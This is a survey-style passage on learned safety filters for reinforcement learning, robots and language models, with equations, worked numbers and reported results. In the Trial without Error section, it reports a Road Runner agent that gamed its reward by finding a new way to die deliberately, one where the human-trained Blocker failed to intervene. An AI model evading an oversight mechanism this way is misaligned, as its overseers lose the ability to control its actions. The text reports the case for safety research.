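*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) doesn't need a discount factor, because it computes the value over a fixed number of future steps, working backwards from the last one. The value covers only failures within those steps.

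### Putting a ceiling on the task value

A filter switches abruptly between the task policy and the safest action. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, build safety into the value that the agent maximises. Without random effects or disturbances, their equation is

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) min{ r, l(s) } + γ min{ r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′), Q_safe(s, a) },

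where r is the reward and Q_safe is the discounted safety value of the agent's current policy. The second minimum puts a ceiling on the task value. If an action leads to failure and Q_safe is sufficiently negative, no future reward can make that action attractive.

In safe states the ceiling should have no effect, so the designer multiplies the safety score by a large constant K. It is large enough if

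K ≥ (2 − γ) r_max / [ (1 − γ) m ],

where r_max is the highest reward and m is the smallest safety margin among the safe policies considered. With γ = 0.99, r_max = 1 and m = 0.1, K has to be at least 1,010. Such large numbers can make training unstable, and in practice the team tunes K by hand.

They prove that, for a finite number of states, learning converges to the highest return any safe policy can achieve, provided it gets close enough to a safe solution. The proof also assumes that Q_safe is negative for every action that could take the agent out of the safe region. Discounting can break this assumption, as the doomed state's value of +0.64 shows, so the theorem doesn't remove the distortion.

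The team tested a neural-network version in 11 simulated environments, with an opponent that pushed the robot towards failure. In each environment, cost averaged at most 0.03 per episode across 1,500 test episodes. The method earned more reward than a least restrictive filter in 10 of the 11 environments. On one walking task, the Lagrangian version of PPO earned a reward of 3,963, compared with 2,870 for the new method, but its average cost was 0.25. These figures are for the finished policies and exclude violations during training.

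### Predicting the probability of failure

*CrossSafe* (2026) notes that researchers also call the discounted Q-function a "safety critic". The term more often refers to a network that predicts the probability of failure. A typical version learns

F(s, a) = 1 if s is a failure, and otherwise γ times the expected F(s′, a′),

where the policy under evaluation chooses a′. Without the discount factor, F is the risk that Geibel and Wysotzki defined, now estimated by a neural network. It has the form of an ordinary return, so standard algorithms can learn it from a signal that only marks failures.

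Srinivasan and colleagues introduced SQRL, a method of this kind, in 2020. SQRL trains the critic beforehand and then uses it to restrict the agent's actions on new tasks (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, 2024). Recovery RL (Thananjeyan and colleagues, 2021) added a separate recovery policy that takes over when the predicted risk is too high, much like the backup policy of 2008. Conservative Safety Critics (Bharadhwaj and colleagues, 2021) deliberately overestimates the risk of unfamiliar actions. All three are now mainly of historical interest, but later methods still use their basic design.

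The two types of network answer different questions:

| | Safety value | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Input from the designer | a graded score | a label for failures |
| Policy it assumes | the safest one, unless the designer fixes another | the one under evaluation |
| Undiscounted result for the car at 13 m and 12 m/s | +1 m | 0 if the policy brakes immediately, 1 if it brakes too late |
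| Threshold | zero, plus a margin for errors | the highest acceptable risk |

The safety value's threshold of zero follows from its definition, but a failure probability has no natural threshold. Zero is impractical because a network rarely outputs exactly zero, so the designer has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Discounting complicates that choice. At γ = 0.99, a failure that is certain to happen in 100 steps has F = 0.37, and one that is certain to happen in 300 steps has F = 0.05, so a threshold of 0.1 would miss the later failure.

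The limit also applies to each decision separately, so Moldovan and Abbeel's objection about repeated risks holds here too. An agent that accepts a 1% risk of immediate failure at each of 100 steps has a 63% chance of failing.

Like the earlier limits on the probability of failure, a failure critic remains useful when no state is completely safe.

Reachability-constrained reinforcement learning (Yu and colleagues, 2022) added the safety value to the constrained framework. The agent maximises its return while keeping the safety value of its own policy at zero or above in every state where this is possible, so it can't offset a violation in one state with caution in another. According to the survey by Ganai and colleagues, the method's largest test used a lidar-based state with 112 variables, compared with 18 for the 2019 work. Neither test included disturbances. Researchers have since exceeded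 these sizes by applying the discounted equation to camera images, as in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025).

### A filter trained with ordinary Q-learning

Sue and colleagues wanted a safety filter that works with standard algorithms and no model. They kept the usual discounted sum and designed a special reward:

- In allowed states, the agent receives between 0 and 1, depending on its distance from the failure set.
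- If it fails at step t of the episode, it receives a penalty of 1/[γᵗ(1 − γ)].

The penalty grows over time to cancel the discount. At γ = 0.99, the rewards before a failure can never add up to more than 100, while the penalty, discounted back to any earlier step, is worth at least 100. Doomed states therefore have negative values and safe states positive ones. The designer doesn't need to know how long a doomed agent can take to fail, which Thomas and colleagues had to assume for their fixed penalty. But the penalty for a failure at step 500 is about 15,200, so the designer has to limit the length of training episodes.

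The filter keeps the task policy's action if its Q-value is above a threshold and otherwise substitutes the action with the highest Q-value. In theory the threshold is zero.

In the first simulation, a point mass had to stay within limits on its position and speed. With the threshold at zero, the learned region lay entirely inside the exact one.

In the second, a car had to reach a goal on the far side of a forbidden circle. The results are averages over ten training runs, each tested on 100 episodes:

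| Method | Average return | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 46.4 | 1.7% |
| Risk-sensitive method from the Recovery RL paper | 13.4 | 85.5% |
| Safety filter | 7.1 | 100% |
| Lagrangian method | 2.8 | 100% |
| Penalty in the reward | −2.1 | 100% |

The filter had the highest return of the three methods without violations, but its return was less than half of the unrestricted policy's. The team found the filter's threshold of 67.38 by search, so this result doesn't confirm that a threshold of zero works. Even 1,000 episodes without a violation are compatible with a failure rate of about 0.3%.

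The team then attached the filter to policies that had not trained with it. The filter kept every episode safe for three of these policies, including one that acted at random, and 98.8% of episodes safe for PPO.

Finally, they tried the filter on a soft silicone limb that bends when electric current heats metal coils inside it. The limb had to stay within 30 degrees of vertical while following a fixed sequence of commands that would otherwise take it past that limit. Without an accurate model of the limb, the team trained the filter in a simulator built from random movements, whose typical error was about 15 degrees. With the threshold raised to 90, the real limb stayed within its limit, but the filter was very restrictive at that setting, and the test covered only one sequence of commands.

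### Learning safety from failures

The main objection to all these networks is that they need examples of failure. If every score in the training data is zero or above, the discounted equation gives every recorded state a value of zero or above, so an agent that has never failed would learn that every state it has visited is safe. A failure-probability critic trained on the same data would predict a zero probability of failure everywhere.

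A graded score solves only part of the problem, because it can indicate that an obstacle is close but not that the agent's brakes are too weak. To learn that a car 10 m from an obstacle and approaching it at 12 m/s cannot stop in time, the network needs data from a crash or other information about braking.

Training also doesn't guarantee that the learned zero line is correct. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) points out that minimising the error in the discounted equation doesn't certify that the resulting network is safe. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee of staying in the safe region no longer strictly holds when neural networks approximate the values.

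One option is to let the failures happen in simulation, where they do no damage, but this works only as well as the simulator matches the robot. In the balance task on flat ground, Chen and colleagues' method mislabelled 0.2% of doomed states in simulation but 20.3% on the real robot. The network trained on recorded outcomes did almost as badly, so a better learning rule alone would probably not have closed that gap.

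Another is to learn from failures and near-failures that someone has already recorded. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, trained a safety value on data from real cars driven at the limits of their grip. A swerve can avoid an obstacle and still make the car spin, so their score combines clearance l₁ with a measure of stability l₂. In the sign convention used here, it is

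l = −(1/κ) log( e^(−κl₁) + e^(−κl₂) ).

This is a smooth approximation of the minimum. It is always slightly lower than the true minimum, so it is conservative. If both scores are 0.1 and κ is 10, the result is 0.03.

They then used the learned value as a cost while training a policy to avoid obstacles on slippery roads. In simulation and with a real vehicle, the policy reached its goal more often than the alternatives and kept larger safety margins. However, someone still had to drive a car to its limits to collect the training data, and the network has little basis for estimating the safety of manoeuvres that the drivers never tried. Policy training also includes safety only as a cost with an adjustable weight, so individual violations are still possible.

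A designer can also make the estimates more cautious, either during training, as in Conservative Safety Critics, or afterwards by raising the threshold. In the steering experiment of Sue and colleagues, higher thresholds made the car safer but reduced its return. The right margin is hard to choose because it varies between situations. For the braking car with γ = 0.99, an extra 0.8 m corrects the discounting error at 12 m/s, but about 3.6 m is needed at 20 m/s. A margin large enough for the worst case is too cautious elsewhere, and nobody knows the worst case for a network with irregular errors.

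The strictest approach is to verify the network after training. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters* proposes translating the network and the safety condition into an optimisation problem. A solver then either proves that the condition holds throughout a region or finds a counterexample. This can turn a learned estimate into a certified region, but verification becomes much harder as networks grow.

Counterexamples can also guide further training. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) notes that training on isolated counterexamples corrects the network only locally, and argues for searching the state space more systematically. It builds on a procedure that first learns models of the robot's movements and of the safety score from data. A proof based on those models applies to the real robot only if the models are accurate.

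## Learning the score from human labels, images and language

The methods described so far need a safety score that a sensor, a simulator or a formula can supply in every state. Nobody can write such a formula for a robot that must not spill an open bag of sweets, because the formula would need the shape of the bag and the position of every sweet, and the robot has only camera images. But anyone can tell from an image whether there are sweets on the table. Researchers have found several ways to turn such judgments into a score.

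### A person with a veto

In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched a learning agent play Atari games and blocked any action that was about to cause a catastrophe. The game received a safe action instead, and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, the team trained a neural network, the *Blocker*, to imitate the person's decisions and used it to supervise the agent for the rest of its training.

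The Blocker scores each action in the current state and stops it if the score exceeds a threshold. The team set this threshold to catch as many catastrophes as possible, even if the Blocker also stopped some harmless actions. The human supervisor had to foresee each catastrophe, so the team chose only ones that a player can avert at the last moment. In Pong, for example, the agent had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen. A supervisor who waited until the last moment couldn't save the car that is 10 m from a wall and moving at 12 m/s.

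The agents learned Pong and Space Invaders without any catastrophes. In Road Runner, losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, but dying at the right moment let the agent repeat that level, where it earned more points than on the next one. The first Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way. It ran along the top of the screen into the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it. This position looked unlike the rest of the game, which is presumably why the Blocker failed to prevent the death.

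The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames. The retrained Blocker reduced the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for an agent without supervision.

The human time this method requires depends on how often the agent attempts a catastrophe. In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds to label each observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and training the Blocker required 120 examples of catastrophes, so labelling took 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or 4.4 hours. An agent that has learned to avoid the catastrophe attempts it only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting 120 examples from it would take 111 days.

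This version of human blocking is now mainly of historical interest, but human interventions are still a common source of training data for robots. *UniIntervene++* (2026) reviews several later methods. In HG-DAgger, a supervisor decides when to take over, and the robot learns from the corrections. RLIF gives the robot a negative reward when the person steps in, so the correction doesn't have to be good. HIL-SERL stores the corrections alongside the robot's own experience. All of these methods need someone to keep watching, so *UniIntervene++* trains a second agent to decide when to step in and what to do, with a person as a last resort.

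Experts also reveal constraints by what they avoid. If a driver in a hurry always takes the long way round a lawn, driving on the lawn is probably forbidden. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) summarises the methods that make this inference. The original methods assume that the expert earns the highest possible reward without breaking an unknown constraint. Any route with a higher reward that the expert didn't take must then break the constraint. Later versions work without a known reward but still assume near-optimal behaviour. If the driver hadn't noticed the shortcut, these methods would infer a rule that doesn't exist.

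### From labelled images to a safety filter

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy need neither expert demonstrations nor a supervisor who looks ahead. Their *latent safety filter* requires only images with labels that mark visible failures. To protect an open bag of Skittles from a robot arm, they built the filter in five steps:

1. They recorded 1,300 runs with two cameras. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, lifted the bag without spilling in 150 and spilled sweets in the other 150.
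2. They trained a *world model* on the recordings. One part of it, the encoder, compresses the camera images into a list of numbers, the *latent state* z. Another part predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action.
3. They labelled the images by hand, marking those with spilled sweets as failures, and trained a small network to give each latent state a score l(z).
4. They trained a safety critic on runs imagined by the world model, using the discounted safety equation from the previous section. This step needed no further spills on the real robot.
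5. During operation, the filter predicts the latent state that a proposed action would lead to. If its value V is above a small margin, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the filter applies the safest action it has learned.

The scoring network in step 3 learns by minimising

average of max(0, δ − l(z)) over safe images + average of max(0, δ + l(z)) over failures,

where δ is a positive number. With δ = 0.75, a safe image that scores 0.5 adds 0.25 to its average, and one that scores 0.75 or more adds nothing. A failure that scores −0.2 adds 0.55. The network therefore learns to give safe images positive scores and failures negative ones.

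People label only failures that have already happened, and the critic learns which earlier states make them unavoidable. In a simulated test, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to push and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. In one recorded failure, the score turned negative at step 28, when the blocks had fallen. V was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip.

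The team checked the method against an exact answer using a simulated car that steers round an obstacle. The filter received only images and the car's heading. It wrongly labelled 0.3% of states safe and 2.1% unsafe. A critic with access to the true position and the true score wrongly labelled 1.1% safe and 0.8% unsafe, so learning from images reduced accuracy only slightly here. When the world model's training data showed the car only going straight or turning left, the filter was too cautious and labelled states unsafe if turning right was the only way to avoid the obstacle.

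The block-lifting test compared the filter with SQRL, which predicts the probability of failure, on 50 starting positions:

| Filter | Lifted safely | Toppled a red block | Didn't finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

SQRL used the same world model and the same failure labels. Halving its risk limit prevented three more failures but stopped the robot from finishing most of its attempts. The latent safety filter had fewer failures and let the robot finish more attempts, though it still failed in one run out of five.

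On the real arm, the team tested the filter with a policy that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end. The bag had been sealed during the demonstrations, so they contained no spills. The policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills were of a single Skittle. A second policy, trained on good demonstrations, lost one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter.

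All the training data showed a red Skittles bag on a wooden table. The filter also prevented spills with green and purple Skittles bags and on a black tablecloth. It failed with two of three kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer and feel more like paper. The team suspects that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar objects but that the world model couldn't predict how they would move.

### Why a classifier's score saturates

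A latent safety filter switches abruptly from the task policy to the safest action, which may prevent spills but also keep the bag on the table. A barrier filter could make a smaller correction, and in theory V can serve as its barrier function. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) found that the V learned by a latent safety filter is poorly suited to that role, and proposed LatentCBF to fix this.

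One cause is that the score *saturates*. The training objective requires only that safe images score above δ and failures below −δ. It doesn't distinguish a bag about to spill from one lying untouched on the table. Training therefore pushes nearly all safe states towards the top of the scale and nearly all failures towards the bottom, with a steep jump in between, so the score carries little more information than a label of +1 or −1.

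For a barrier filter, an action a is acceptable in state z if

Q(z, a) − ε ≥ ρ ( Q(z, a*) − ε ),

where a* is the safest action, ε is a small margin for errors and ρ sets how fast safety may decline. Let ε = 0.05 and ρ = 0.85. If the score has saturated, the safest action might have a value of 0.95 and a sharp pull on the bag 0.93. The condition requires only 0.815, so the filter allows the pull. A few steps later all the values collapse together, and a small correction is no longer enough. With a graded score, the safest action might have a value of 0.45 and the sharp pull 0.20. The condition then requires 0.39, and the filter rejects the pull while there is still time for a gentler movement.

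Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues prove a bound that links the steepness of V to that of l. Let L_l and L_V be the Lipschitz constants of l and V. Let L_f be the largest factor by which one step can increase the distance between two states when the agent takes the same action in both. The discounted equation gives a weight of 1 − γ to the current score and a weight of γ to the lower of that score and the best next value. Between two states a distance D apart, the first part differs by at most (1 − γ)L_l D. The lower value in the second part differs by at most L_l D or L_f L_V D, whichever is larger. Therefore

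L_V ≤ (1 − γ) L_l + γ max{ L_l, L_f L_V }.

If L_l is the larger of the two, this gives L_V ≤ L_l. Otherwise, solving for L_V gives L_V ≤ L_l (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f), provided that γL_f is below 1. Together,

L_V ≤ L_l · max{ 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f) }.

A smooth score therefore guarantees a smooth V. The researchers also conclude that a smooth V requires a smooth score, but an upper bound doesn't establish this. Their evidence comes from a simulated car, for which they computed V on a grid. All the sampled actions were about equally safe according to the V computed from a classifier's score, but about half were less safe according to the V computed from a smooth score.

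The condition on L_f is also strict. The robot experiments used γ = 0.995, so L_f must be below about 1.005. Even at L_f = 1.004, V can be about five times as steep as l. Contact between objects easily breaks this condition, because a block pushed slightly too far falls over while one pushed slightly less stays upright. The paper acknowledges that the assumptions may not hold in a latent space, and uses the theorem as a reason to make l smoother.

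### A smoother score from the same labels

Asking people to rate how close each image is to a spill would take far more work than asking whether it shows one. LatentCBF keeps the yes-or-no labels and changes the training objective. It borrows a technique from Wasserstein GANs, a type of image generator, and combines three terms:

- the average score of failures minus the average score of safe states, which pushes the two groups apart;
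- a *gradient penalty*, (‖∇l‖ − β)², which keeps the slope of the score near a chosen value β;
- the earlier classification objective with δ = 0, which puts the zero line between safe states and failures.

Training calculates the gradient penalty at random points on straight lines between safe and failed latent states. If two such states are 6 units apart and β is 0.1, the score should change gradually along the line, by about 0.6 in total. The third term is necessary because adding a constant to every score would not change the other two terms.

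In simulated drives past two obstacles, this reduced the largest single-step change in score from 1.2 to 0.17. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, but failures misclassified as safe rose from 0.63% to 1.0% of all states, while safe states misclassified as failures fell from 2.5% to 0.6%.

The new score is graded, but it measures distance in the latent space. The labels don't record how near an image is to a spill, so a score of 0.2 needn't mean half as much clearance as a score of 0.4.

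The other problem is the critic's training data, which normally comes from runs in which the safety policy chooses the actions. That policy may never grasp the bag, so a barrier filter has to rely on the critic to evaluate grasping, dragging and lifting, which are rare in the critic's training data. LatentCBF therefore has the task policy choose the actions in half of the imagined runs. Without this change, when an unsafe lift was replayed on the real robot, the filter allowed erratic movements and the bag spilled in 20% of trials.

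To find a small correction, LatentCBF samples thousands of actions from the task policy and the safety policy, discards those that fail the barrier condition, and applies the remaining one closest to the task policy's choice. Checking 7,600 actions takes about 10 milliseconds because the critic scores each action directly. Using the world model to predict the result of each action first made the computer run out of memory at 50 actions.

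In the simulated drives, the task policy alone avoided the obstacles 41% of the time. With the smoother score, adding either a switching filter or the barrier filter raised this to 100%. The barrier filter's corrections were on average 45% smaller than the switching filter's with the smoother score, but only 13% smaller with the ordinary classifier.

The team then returned to the bag of Skittles, with a task policy that had learned both safe and unsafe ways of lifting it. Each method had 20 trials from each of three starting positions:

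| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching filter with the smoother score | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier filter with an ordinary classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented every spill. The first two did not increase the number of completed lifts, because on average the arm stalled where it would otherwise have spilled. LatentCBF guided the arm to a safer grip and more than doubled the success rate.

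The size of the gain depends on the choice of starting positions. From one position, the task policy always spilled, and LatentCBF made all 20 lifts succeed. From another, the policy was already safe every time. From the third, success rose only from 15% to 40%, partly because the corrections moved the arm into situations the task policy hadn't learned to handle. LatentCBF had no spills in 60 trials, but its true spill rate could still be as high as about 5%.

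### Constraints chosen at run time

A latent safety filter enforces the constraint it was trained on. If its owner wants to protect a different part of the table, someone has to label images again and retrain the critic. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, let the user specify a constraint by showing the robot an image of the unwanted result. In the convention used here, the score is

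l(z) = −sim(z, z_c) − δ,

where z_c is the latent state of the user's image, sim is a similarity between −1 and 1, and δ is a threshold. With δ = −0.8, a state with a similarity of 0.9 scores −0.1 and counts as a failure, while one with a similarity of 0.3 scores +0.5.

The similarity measure has to reflect what matters for safety, and similarity between raw latent states doesn't. The team therefore trained an extra network to compare images by the positions of the objects in them. In a simulated driving test, the filter labelled 48% of unsafe states as safe without this network and 8.2% with it. The error was 4.1% for a filter trained on one fixed constraint.

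The team set the threshold with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that chooses a cut-off from labelled examples. Suppose a user has 99 pairs of images that show the same failure and wants to recognise at least 90% of such pairs. The method sorts their values of −sim from lowest to highest and uses the 90th as δ. If future pairs come from the same source, each falls within the threshold with at least 90% probability. The guarantee covers only the score, so errors in V can still weaken the filter. For more caution, the user can choose 99%, which keeps the robot further from the forbidden result without retraining.

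During training, AnySafe treats any image from the world model's data as a possible constraint. In a test on a real arm, a person used a brush to sweep chocolates towards regions that the constraint images marked as forbidden. The chocolates came within the threshold distance of these regions less than 2% of the time. AnySafe also recognised a forbidden region that lay between those of two specialised filters, which both missed it. The method assumes that constraint images resemble the world model's training data. It also needs labels for object positions, which take more work than yes-or-no labels.

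Users can also state constraints in words, but robot policies that accept written instructions don't reliably obey them. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) told one such policy not to hit or grasp any object, and it still tried to grasp a bowl and repeatedly hit a box on the way. They therefore gave the constraint to a separate safety filter. A vision-language model combines the camera views, the written constraint and the robot's position into one latent state. A single critic, trained on these states, covers all the constraints.

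For constraints such as "avoid the wine bottle", the training score was the distance to the named object minus a minimum clearance, which the simulator supplied. The words only determine which object the score refers to.

In simulation, the filter reduced collisions from 76% to 46% of episodes when the robot had to move a block past obstacles, and from 84% to 72% when it had to wipe a table. But successful block deliveries fell from 100% to 40%, and the share of dirt wiped away fell from 62% to 6%. Even when the filter used exact object positions instead of images, collisions still occurred in 46% and 48% of episodes, so better vision alone would not solve the problem.

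The filter responded to the constraint's words. In the block-moving task, the robot hit the forbidden object in 26% of trials when the task controller steered towards it, compared with 74% when the controller steered towards an object that the constraint didn't mention. Collisions with the forbidden object rose to 52% when the filter was tested with objects that weren't in its training data. In this form, the filter is also too slow for a real robot, because it takes about 220 milliseconds per step and the control loop allows 50.

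### Asking a model to judge failure

A vision-language model that could recognise any failure described in words would remove the need for both the simulator's score and human labels. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven such models on 500 simulated images, half of which showed a failure. Each model received two camera views and a constraint that named one or two objects. Touching or toppling a named object counted as a failure, even if the robot did it with something it was holding. The table shows six of the models:

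| Model | Failures recognised | Safe images recognised | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 95.2% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 91.2% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 55.2% | 77.6% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.2% | 94.8% | 64.0% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 35.6% | 60.6% |
| Cosmos v3 Super | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |

The most accurate model missed 44% of the failures and raised a false alarm on 5% of the safe images. For a safety filter, missed failures are worse than false alarms. Five of the eleven models recognised fewer than 10% of the failures and reached about 50% accuracy by classifying almost every image as safe. RoboBrain2.0-32B, by contrast, raised false alarms on 64% of the safe images.

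Short image sequences didn't help. Gemini recognised only 38% of the ten-frame sequences that contained a failure. The best model at ranking two images by safety, GPT-5.5, was right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the difficulty is basic perception. Gemini correctly identified what the gripper was holding in 74% of images, and GPT-5.5 in 46%.

Tabbara and colleagues conclude that these models might help label training data but can't yet define the failure set on their own. Newer general-purpose models have appeared since, and they may already be better judges than these figures indicate.

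### One filter for several robots

A robot with longer arms may need a different filter even if the constraint stays the same, because a hand movement that is safe for one robot can push another's elbow into an obstacle. *CrossSafe* trains a single critic and safety policy for several two-armed robots. The critic receives the position and speed of each arm segment, and the distance and direction from each segment to the surrounding objects. The safety policy controls individual joints instead of the hand's path, so it can move the elbow out of the way.

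In simulation, the filter was trained on four robots and reduced collisions on a fifth without further training. Training on four robots worked better than on one. The score was again about collisions, so these tests show that a learned filter can transfer between robots, but not that judgments about spills would too.

### Scoring what a language model writes

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so researchers can treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. CBF-LLM, from 2024, applies a barrier filter to this process. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), a survey, explains that in such filters a classifier rates the toxicity of the text, and the filter removes words that would violate the safety constraint. Such classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled.

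Suppose the toxicity limit is 0.5 and the text so far has a rating of 0.1. The score is the limit minus the rating, or 0.4. If each step must keep at least 80% of the score, the next score must be at least 0.32, so the next word can raise the rating to at most 0.18. The filter rejects a word that would raise the rating to 0.3, even though that is within the limit.

The survey also describes a theorem that helps find a valid barrier function. Under mild technical conditions, if the filter can add one token in front of the text, a toxicity classifier is a barrier function for almost every choice of the language model's weights. But the theorem concerns only the classifier's rating, so harmful text that the classifier rates as harmless can still pass the filter.

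Existing filters of this kind also let text come arbitrarily close to the limit. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, add a minimum clearance. They prove that text starting with enough clearance keeps it, and calculate how large a disturbance the filter can tolerate. The proof holds only if the filter can steer the model's internal state in every necessary direction and the classifier responds to the change.

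Other methods score the model's internal activations instead of the text. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) represents the safe set by several linear inequalities,

φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ for every k,

where f is the list of activations and the method learns the directions φₖ and limits ξₖ. As with other combined rules, the safety score is the smallest of the margins ξₖ − φₖ · f.

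The inequalities separate the activations for safe text from those for unsafe text. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026), a follow-up, explains that the method can detect and steer unsafe outputs without changing the model's weights. Different inequalities tend to respond to different kinds of harm, so which inequality is violated gives some indication of the kind of harm. In the follow-up's experiments, training produced a boundary with just two planes. *BarrierSteer* (2026) uses learned classifiers of this kind as barrier functions and corrects the activations while the model generates text.

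Looking far ahead adds little when the aim is to avoid offensive text. The model can almost always stop before it writes the next word, so stopping is a reliable backup policy and few partial texts make offensive output unavoidable. Looking ahead matters more when a language model controls something outside the conversation, because stopping may itself be unsafe. For example, a driving assistant that refuses to act at high speed may cause a crash.

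Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, therefore replace refusal with a filter that substitutes safe actions for risky ones. The filter uses reinforcement learning to predict, from the model's internal representation of the situation, which actions will lead to disaster. They tested it on language-model agents in simulated driving and online commerce, defining failure by outcomes such as a collision or bankruptcy, regardless of the agent's wording. The filter reliably steered the agents away from these outcomes and preserved their performance on the task.

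## How a safety score can be wrong

Even a perfect filter can let the agent enter a harmful state if that state's safety score is wrongly positive. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential early list of research problems, describes how engineers usually avoid catastrophes during learning by hard-coding a response to each known danger. For example, they might make a helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. The paper argues that this works well only when few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance.

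### A rule that nobody wrote

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that is told to clean the kitchen and might mix bleach with ammonia, which produces toxic gas. Suppose the robot's safety score is the minimum of its scores for three rules, on collisions, gripping force and spills. None of these rules covers mixing chemicals, so the score can stay positive while the gas forms. Leaving out a rule can raise the minimum but never lower it, so this mistake can only make the score too permissive.

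According to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the list of possible failures would probably be very long for an agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation. Researchers have mostly left others to write this list. Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues reviewed 72 papers for *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and found no general definition of risk. They note that experts in each field often have to work out the right reward values themselves.

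### Heat that a camera can't see

A correct safety rule is of little use if the agent can't observe what the rule depends on. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and a latent safety filter had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72 °C. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials when it had both a colour camera and a thermal camera, but failed to in 17 of 20 when it had only the colour camera.

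Both filters learned from the same correct labels, which came from the thermal camera. The team then trained a third filter that received only colour images but had to predict the thermal images during training. It lifted the pan every time, though usually earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures. It had apparently learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it couldn't estimate the wax's temperature.

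### Distance as a stand-in for harm

Many scores measure clearance because clearance is easy to measure. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, simulated a hazard that clearance from a single object describes badly. A metal object can short-circuit a charged battery if it comes close to both terminals at once, but not if it comes close to only one. If d₁ and d₂ are the distances to the terminals and ρ is the required margin, the matching score is

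l = max(d₁, d₂) − ρ,

because one large distance is enough for safety. The conventional score uses the smaller distance and so forbids many harmless positions. With a margin of 20 mm, it would have rejected 10.9% of an unfiltered robot's steps, compared with 0.2% for the matching score.

Physical contact was a worse proxy. The robot touched nothing in two thirds of the hazardous events. A filter that reacted to contact intervened on 9.7% of actions without reducing the hazard, and it lost 17 successful runs and gained two.

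The margin mattered more than the choice between the two distance scores. Cao and colleagues counted a run as hazardous if the load came within 20 mm of both terminals. Without a filter, 26.9% of runs were hazardous. With the matching score, a margin of 5 mm gave a rate of 31.2%, so the filter did not reduce hazardous runs, while a margin of 20 mm lowered the rate to 1.6%. The conventional score reached the same rate with a margin of 10 mm and a similar success rate, because a load on its way to both terminals first came close to one of them. Too large a margin makes the filter too restrictive. At 40 mm, the conventional score would have rejected 41.9% of the unfiltered robot's steps.

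### The second sleeping pill

Some harm depends on what happened earlier. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which a user asks a robot to put a sleeping pill in grandma's milk and says she must never take more than one a night. After an unrelated task, the user asks for another pill. The first pill is allowed and the second is not. If the scene looks the same both times, a score based only on the current image cannot be right both times.

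The standard remedy is to add memory to the state. If m is the number of pills already given that night, the score can be

l(s, m) = 1 − m,

which is 0 after the first pill and −1 after the second. Once the state includes m, the usual equations for V apply again.

Adding memory enlarges the state space, because every possible value of the memory needs its own copy of the original states. Remembering ten independent yes-or-no facts requires 2¹⁰ = 1,024 copies, which turns a grid of one million cells into one of about a billion. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) combines the original state with a list of subgoals and a record of progress through the task's rules. Sauté RL adds the remaining safety budget to the state. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) mentions Sauté RL alongside work that adds the running total of costs. That work also proved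 hardness results for limits that must hold at every step, so adding memory doesn't always make a problem practical to solve.

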